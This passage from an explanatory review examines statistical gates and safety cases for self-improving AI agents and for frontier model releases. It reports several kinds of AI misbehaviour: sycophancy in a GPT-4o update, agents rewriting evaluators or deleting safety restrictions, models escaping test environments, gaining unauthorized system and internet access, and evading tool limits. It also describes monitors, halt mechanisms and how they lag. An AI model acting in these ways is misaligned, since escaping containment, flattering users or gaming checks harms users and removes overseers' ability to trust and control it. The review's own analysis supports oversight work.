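A second simulation mixed helpful, useless and harmful changes. When each candidate change had its own 5 per cent test, between 3.35 and 3.95 per cent of runs included a false adoption. The fixed error budget cut this to between 0.15 and 0.20 per cent, but nearly all the false adoptions it prevented were of changes that had no effect. In the settings where the largest available gain was 0.10, the agent adopted only about 0.32 improvements per run under the budget, compared with 1.3 or more under separate tests, and gained only about a quarter as much.

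Wu and colleagues also ran the gate on a real image classifier, but for only two attempts. The first candidate, trained further at a lower learning rate, beat its parent by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 random draws from a pool of images, and the gate adopted it. The second scored 0.43 points higher than its parent on the development data. On 25,000 new draws, it was right when its parent was wrong 401 times and wrong when its parent was right 405 times, so the gate rejected it. Each test took about 32 seconds of computing, while training the models took about four hours, so verification can take little computing compared with training if someone has already labelled the data.

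### How much data a shrinking budget needs

For a simple test with a sample size fixed in advance, Wu and colleagues show that a sample larger than

(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))²

is enough to adopt a candidate whose true gain is μ with probability at least 1 − β. With δ = 0.05, α_k = 0.05/[k(k+1)] and β = 0.1, so that a real improvement passes 90 per cent of the time, the formula gives:

| Attempt | Permitted error | Sample for a gain of 0.05 | Sample for a gain of 0.01 |
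| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 1 in 40 | 9,500 | 236,000 |
| 100th | 1 in 202,000 | 20,000 | 503,000 |
| 10,000th | 1 in 2 billion | 30,000 | 755,000 |

The required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Ten thousand attempts reduce the permitted error by a factor of 50 million but only about triple the sample. The size of the gain has a much larger effect, since confirming a gain one-fifth as large takes 25 times the data. An agent that has already made its easy improvements will therefore need much more data to confirm further ones, mainly because they are small.

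These sample sizes are sufficient, and a better test may need fewer observations. But if the sample cannot grow, a shrinking error budget soon blocks good changes, as it did with medical updates. In the second simulation, each test could use at most 512 observations. At the tenth attempt, a candidate with a gain of 0.10 had a 4.6 per cent chance of passing the full test. No valid test with 512 observations could have passed it more than 14.6 per cent of the time, and by the fortieth attempt this limit had fallen to 4.0 per cent.

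Wu and colleagues prove that adoptions must eventually stop under such a cap. Suppose each test uses at most N independent observations of +1 or −1. Any sequence of results is at most 2^N times as likely under a real improvement as under no change at all. The chance of adopting the improvement is therefore at most 2^N × α_k, and the expected number of adoptions over an infinite future is at most 2^N × δ. For N = 512 and δ = 0.05, this bound has 153 digits, so it is no use for predicting when a real agent would stop.

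### A limit for gates of fixed accuracy

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, proves a similar limit and draws a stronger conclusion from it. The gate here is a classifier that labels a proposed change safe or unsafe based on its features. Safe and unsafe changes overlap in these features, so any gate that accepts some safe changes also accepts some unsafe ones. Scrivens asks whether such a gate can keep its total risk finite while accepting safe changes forever.

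In the main example, each change gets a score drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for unsafe changes or 1 for safe ones. With a cutoff halfway between the means, the gate would classify 69 per cent of changes correctly. Suppose the false-acceptance rates add up to 1 over a million steps, which would mean one unsafe acceptance on average if every proposal were unsafe. The best policy spreads this risk evenly, at one in a million per step.

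A normal variable exceeds its mean by 4.753 standard deviations with probability one in a million, so the gate must accept only scores above 4.753. A safe change reaches that score only if it lies 3.753 standard deviations above its own mean, which has a probability of 0.0000872. In symbols, with Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

1,000,000 × Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.000001) + 1) ≈ 87.

Even if all million proposals were safe, the gate would accept only about 87 of them. With a total risk of 0.05, it would accept about 8. The maximum grows slowly with the length of the run. With a total risk of 1, it is about 9 in a hundred steps and 33 in ten thousand. Scrivens also proves that if the false-acceptance rate falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1, the expected number of safe changes accepted is finite even over an endless run. This second result does not apply to some schedules that fall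 more slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n), but the limit for any finite number of steps still does.

The calculation is correct, but it depends on the gate never becoming more accurate. If the gate can average several independent scores for the same change, the standard deviation shrinks. With 23 scores per change, the two distributions lie about 4.8 standard deviations apart. At the same false-acceptance rate of one in a million, the gate then accepts slightly more than half of all safe changes, or over 500,000 in a million steps. The Statistical Gödel Machine can use fresh data in this way, and the number of scores it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Scrivens extends the theorem to changing distributions, but only if the difference between the safe and unsafe distributions stays within a fixed bound. Averaging ever more scores per change would exceed that bound.

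The limit is still relevant to a classifier that uses little compute and judges changes without running the agent on new tasks. A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), tested such classifiers on a simulated robot controller with 240 parameters. A fixed neural network accepted 37 per cent of unsafe changes on average. A network retrained every 50 steps rejected every change after step 42. But two other kinds of gate accepted no unsafe changes when they could run the full safety test on each change. In practice, developers therefore have to choose how much testing to do on each change.

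### A verifier needs a definition of safety

Scrivens recommends proof instead of classification. Suppose a robot controller is known to stay at least m from every obstacle on a fixed list of journeys, and changing its parameters by a distance d moves its path by at most L × d. Any controller within a distance m/L of the original then also avoids the obstacles on those journeys, so a gate can accept it with no risk of error. To go further, the agent must show that a new controller is safe and work out a new safe distance around it.

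Scrivens reports that this gate accepted all 500 changes to the 240-parameter controller, and that all were safe. However, the ball had a radius of only 0.0073, whereas the changes in the classifier tests were typically about 0.15 long. The verifier accepted every change because Scrivens had made the changes about 30 times smaller.

What the gate should prove is much harder to define for language models. In a test on the small model GPT-2, Scrivens called a version safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was less than twice that of the original. A model could meet this standard while giving fluent instructions for a crime. All 50 changes inside the ball met the standard, but so did 92 of the 100 outside it. The constant L was also an estimate, so the result was not a proof.

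A larger test, on a model with 7.6 billion parameters, redrew the ball 42 times during 200 training steps and found no violations. Scrivens writes that the test checks the mechanism, "not the adequacy of the safety oracle" (the procedure that decides whether a version is safe). A stricter procedure with 50 prompts found 20 violations that a simpler one had missed, so the usefulness of a safety proof depends on how the procedure defines safety.

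### Certificates in working agents

Most current self-improving agents keep the underlying language model fixed and change its harness, meaning the prompts, tools and code around it. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes such an agent for repairing software. Its gate for harness edits builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine and divides an error budget over an unlimited number of edits. Sengupta points out that one natural-looking schedule for dividing the budget would use 1.69 times the intended total and silently invalidate the guarantee.

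Sengupta tested the full system without this gate because a round with the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 for the rest of the system. In a separate run with only the gate switched on, it accepted no edits. That run solved 36 of 52 problems and the control solved 29 with the same configuration, so the difference of seven was due to chance. The full system without the gate solved 34. Sengupta attributes the five extra problems to its algorithms, but a single run can't establish that, since an unchanged agent can gain seven by chance. A second model gained four problems.

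The gate would also have offered a weaker guarantee than the original, because it can admit an edit whose estimated lower bound is slightly negative. Small losses could therefore accumulate. Sengupta acknowledges that nobody has proved the combined system safe when the agent's edits change the tasks and data the gate uses to evaluate it.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study a different problem, that an edit which repairs old failures may break tasks the agent used to do well. Let Z be the current failure rate, L the amount by which the edit raises the overall score through tasks the agent failed, and D the average size of the change on tasks it did well. Then

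overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D.

If the agent fails 30 per cent of tasks and the gate allows D to be 0.05, the repairs must add more than 0.035 to the overall score. The gate estimates the net gain from all three quantities, subtracts a margin for error and adopts the edit only if the result is positive. If the error levels for a planned series of edits add up to β, the total gain is at least the sum of the certified gains with probability 1 − β.

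This rule stops working as the agent approaches a perfect score, because it treats the whole permitted change D as a possible loss. If each task counts as either a success or a failure, D may be up to 0.05, and measurement errors add up to 0.03, then once the agent succeeds on about 92 per cent of tasks, the gate can't approve any edit unless its estimates are off by more than the stated errors. Cai and colleagues give a second rule that can approve edits at higher success rates, because it subtracts the losses measured for the particular edit. They also prove that, in the worst case, the number of test runs any valid gate needs grows at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the remaining distance to a perfect score.

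Their experiment on data science problems shows how many good edits a gate can reject. The agent produced 288 outputs, and about 95 of them appeared to meet the target for gains and losses in later evaluations. The gate, which had 48 validation tasks in each setting, approved two. It rejected one edit with an estimated contribution of 0.146 from repaired tasks because the lower bound was 0.038 and the rule required 0.05. Further runs raised the lower bound to 0.055 on a separate set of tasks, confirming that the edit was a real improvement.

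### A higher score is not a safer agent

An earlier version of this paper was titled *Safe harness self-evolution*. The current title replaces "safe" with "reliable", which is more accurate because the certificates concern average scores. Suppose an edit raises a coding agent's success rate from 70 to 75 per cent but also makes it delete a user's files in one task out of 10,000. If each deletion counts as one failed task, deletions lower the success rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. The edit is still a true improvement by the gate's standard, so adopting it isn't an error. There is also a 39 per cent chance that no deletion occurs in the 9,500 tasks of the first test.

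A designer could use safety as the score, but a gate that requires strict improvement would then reject every useful edit that leaves safety unchanged. Permitting small losses would bring back bio-creep. The designer could instead add a second test that requires every version to meet a fixed limit on harm. Showing that fewer than one task in 10,000 causes harm would take about 37,000 tasks at the error level allotted to the first attempt and 122,000 at the level allotted to the hundredth, even if none of those tasks causes harm. Someone must also be able to recognize harm when it occurs.

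Edits that are safe on their own can also be dangerous in combination. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example in which one edit adds Bob to a group that may access bank accounts, and another adds a new account to the agent's memory. Bob gains access to that account only when both edits are active. In three sets of safety tests, they combined edits that were each safe and preserved performance on their own. They found 43 dangerous pairs, including 22 among 157 eligible pairs in a simulated banking environment, and 18 groups of three that became unsafe only when all three edits were active.

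The Statistical Gödel Machine compares complete versions, so each test includes all the edits adopted so far. This can catch a dangerous combination of edits only if the test tasks trigger it and the score penalizes the result. Zhang and colleagues instead check combinations while the agent is running, before an action takes effect. Their monitor checked 20 to 34 per cent of proposed actions and reduced the failure rate to at most 1.27 per cent, but it provides no statistical guarantee.

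All the certificates become meaningless if the agent can raise its score without doing better work. If it finds the answers to the test or rewrites the scoring program, its measured score rises, and more data only strengthen the gate's evidence for the increase. Wu and colleagues therefore require a protected layer that the agent can't change, containing the evaluator, the test data, the gate and the record of how much of the error budget has been used. A change to the evaluator needs a separate justification, because certificates issued under the old evaluator don't cover the change.

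Developers of other self-editing agents take similar precautions. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent may delete safety restrictions from its harness or bypass the task during evaluation. The paper places safeguards outside the part the agent can edit and recommends that people review new code before using it. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) lets the agent edit a local evaluator, but only when that evaluator's results differ from those of the real-world evaluator. These edits follow different rules from edits to the agent's guidance.

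Write protection doesn't stop every kind of influence. In Sengupta's system, a language model writes the tests that guide the agent's repairs. The system uses a test only if the unrepaired program fails it, but the test may still miss the real fault. In an experiment, the official tests can reveal such a mistake because they stay hidden until the end, but an agent working on a new problem usually has no official tests. Repeated feedback can also cause a gate to make wrong decisions even when nobody has changed its evaluator. The image classifier's certificates apply to one fixed pool of images, and Wu and colleagues note that an agent could learn to score better on that pool without getting better at recognizing new images.

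## AI companies: live updates and training runs

Companies that train large language models also have to decide which new versions to adopt. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of such decisions and of what went wrong. These accounts mostly describe staff weighing test results against other evidence, without a stated limit on the chance of a wrong decision.

### An update that users liked

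On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

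The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Harness edits can also be dangerous in combination even when each is safe alone, as the previous section described. OpenAI tested the combined model, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

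The tests OpenAI did run, including those of behaviour, generally gave good results. In an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. Some expert testers, however, reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose the good scores over their impressions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

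A larger A/B test would probably have made the mistake more likely. Users often approve of agreeable answers, so sycophancy can raise the score that is supposed to reveal a bad update. If 55 per cent of users prefer the sycophantic version, that result is about 3 standard errors above an even split with 1,000 comparisons, and about 32 above with 100,000. The update would also have passed a gate with a strict error budget, because users really did prefer it.

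An update can also raise the average score while causing rare harms that a small test misses, such as the coding agent's file deletions in the earlier example. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so an update that seriously harmed one in 10,000 of them would have harmed 50,000 people.

OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of completing the release. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a release, even when the only evidence is indirect or comes from testers' judgment. It also planned to try some versions on volunteers before release.

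These checks give an end-of-training assurance about each version at release. They mostly concern average scores and preferences, and OpenAI gave no error rate for them. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but its account includes no estimate of how many bad updates such a process would let through.

### Harm during training

Testing a model before release can't prevent harm it causes before the tests. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems and their risks, warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a model could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's computers while only staff were using it, or even during training.

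In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment during an internal security test. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A guarantee that begins at release would not have covered that model.

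OpenAI slowed its training because of the July incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyberattack ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the post appeared on 18 August.

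OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which before July had not covered every training run that used tools. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical boundary, they alert staff. OpenAI expects the staff to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as running the monitored models.

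On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access during training. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours, five times as long as the August rule allowed for the most serious alerts. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

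### Reviews between stages

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages of a model's life:

| Stage | Access | Main safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Isolated environments without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | The internet, company code and internal messages | Alignment tests, filters against misuse, monitoring |
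| Public release | Outside users and organizations | The same tests and filters, outside testing, later investigation of misuse |

The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to each new stage. OpenAI has withheld some models that did not yet meet its standards, GPT-6.1 Astra among them, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). During research, the company relies mainly on isolation because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm, though it doesn't claim the isolation is unbreakable.

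The reviews provide assurance at two moments, when staff start using the model outside the research environment and when the public does. Monitoring covers the time in between and the training itself, so in that sense it is meant to cover every moment. However, the August post gives no rate of missed incidents. The betting monitors described earlier don't limit missed alarms either, but they have a proven limit on false alarms.

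According to the November account, a central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, whether the order comes from a person or an automatic rule. That limit doesn't include the time needed to notice a problem. In September, most of the delay came between detecting the problem and deciding to stop the model. OpenAI has since made the pause automatic when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

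Even short detection delays matter when many agents work at once. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Together, that many agents do about 97 hours of work in 35 seconds. In the 15 minutes that detection could take in September, they would do 2,500 hours of work.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the documents would form a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of capability may bring unforeseen behaviour.

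### Incidents without a denominator

EconoTimes reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which its agents allegedly escaped from testing environments. Converting such a count into a rate requires knowing how many opportunities the agents had to escape, which can be hard to define.

Searches of transcripts can miss serious incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security evaluations in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed the fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic discovered in August while preparing transcripts for METR. The company then searched about 481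 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no further cases as severe.

Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million, about 2,600 times lower. Most of the difference probably comes from adding transcripts in which the model had little opportunity to do this kind of harm. Neither rate is a good estimate of the risk in a new evaluation with the same configuration error. The search also relied on Claude to recognize misconduct by Claude, so the count could be missing a type of incident that Claude tends to overlook.

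A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases. Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained restricted data and evaded limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases identified so far had minimal impact, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

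That judgment covers the harm already done by known cases. It has no error rate and doesn't bound the harm the next evaluation might do. It can also change when new cases come to light, as the January incident did after about seven months.

### A claim about the models of 15 July

Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months. The August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the models the company had on 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. It concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The previous report had rated this risk "very low", according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

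The report's argument expresses likelihoods in words instead of numbers. It calls severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour and has escaped notice "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Reading these phrases as 5 and 60 per cent gives a 2 per cent chance that such misalignment exists and that the safeguards would fail against it, while reading them as 1 and 80 per cent gives 0.2 per cent, a tenfold difference. A catastrophe would need further conditions, such as a model capable of causing one.

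METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

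An assessment is weak evidence if it would probably reach the same conclusion whether the risk was low or high. Suppose it would find "low risk" 95 per cent of the time if the risk were low and 80 per cent of the time if it were high. That finding multiplies the odds in favour of low risk by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so someone who was 90 per cent confident that the risk was low should become only about 91 per cent confident.

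The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and METR didn't change its conclusions.

METR had much more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered AI systems that speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

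The assurance therefore applies to a group of models at one date. METR published its first review 97 days after that date. An argument based on limited capabilities is also likely to expire sooner than one based on alignment, because each new generation of models is meant to be more capable. The evidence for a past date can also weaken later. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed a gap in the company's filters against help with chemical and biological weapons that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and Anthropic rated that risk higher as a result.

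### Three million trials without a failure

Could a company replace such judgments with a statistical bound? For rare harms, the required number of trials is very large. Suppose it wants 95 per cent confidence that a model causes severe harm in fewer than one task in a million. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, the chance of n independent tasks without harm would be

(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

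This falls to 5 per cent when n is about (ln 20)/0.000001, or 2,996,000. The company therefore needs about three million trials without a failure. If it decides in advance to tolerate one failure, it needs 4.7 million trials, and if it decides to tolerate two, it needs 6.3 million.

A betting test gives an anytime version. The largest possible bet against the claim that the rate is at least one in a million multiplies the tester's wealth by 1/0.999999 after each safe trial and loses everything at the first failure. The wealth reaches 20 after the same three million safe trials, so the tester can check the results at any time without needing more trials. Betting half as much takes about six million safe trials to reach 20, but a failure then only halves the wealth, and another 1.4 million safe trials restore it.

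At one task a minute, three million trials would take one copy of the model 5.7 years, or a thousand copies about two days. A chatbot with 500 million users who each have one conversation a week completes about three million conversations in an hour. But then the users bear the risk of the test, and someone has to examine every conversation for harm. Even one severe harm per million conversations would mean about 500 severe harms a week.

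The trials must be independent and resemble real use. If a company runs each of 1,000 tasks 3,000 times, it learns a lot about those tasks but may have little more than 1,000 independent pieces of evidence about other tasks. A thousand independent trials without failure support an upper bound of only about 0.3 per cent on the failure rate. Anthropic's four incidents all came from evaluations built by the same partner, so one error affected many runs. Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its risk assessment, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses it as a problem for standard tests.

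Missed harms further raise the number of trials needed. If reviewers recognize three out of four severe harms, the company needs four million trials in which they find none. No number of trials can bound the rate of a kind of harm that reviewers never recognize.

### What an update does to the count

The three million trials apply to only one version of the model. An update may change the failure rate, so the trials have to start again. The original GPT-4o and its five major updates would have needed about 18 million trials in all. To be 95 per cent confident in all six claims together, the company would have to divide the 5 per cent chance of error among them, which raises the total to about 29 million. A model that learned after every conversation would change before completing even one trial.

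Evidence from the old version can carry over to the new one if the company can show that the update changed very little. Let p be the old version's failure rate, and let η be the largest amount by which the update can change the probability of any set of outcomes, averaged over tasks. The new failure rate is then at most p + η. To keep this sum below one in a million, the company could show that p and η are each below one in two million. Showing this for p takes about six million trials without failure. Showing it for η by sampling the new version would take at least about six million more, even if reviewers could immediately recognize every changed outcome. This approach therefore saves work only if the company can bound η another way, for example by proving that the update can't affect certain outputs.

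Evidence about the model's surroundings may be more likely to stay valid after an update. If a computer has no physical connection to any network, replacing the model on it doesn't create one. But most research environments have some connections, and a more capable model may find a way through barriers that stopped its predecessor. OpenAI learned from the July incident that isolation alone could not contain a highly capable model. The company now has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. Such attacks can reveal more weaknesses than millions of routine tasks, but they aren't a random sample of future behaviour, so failed attempts can't be used to estimate an error rate.
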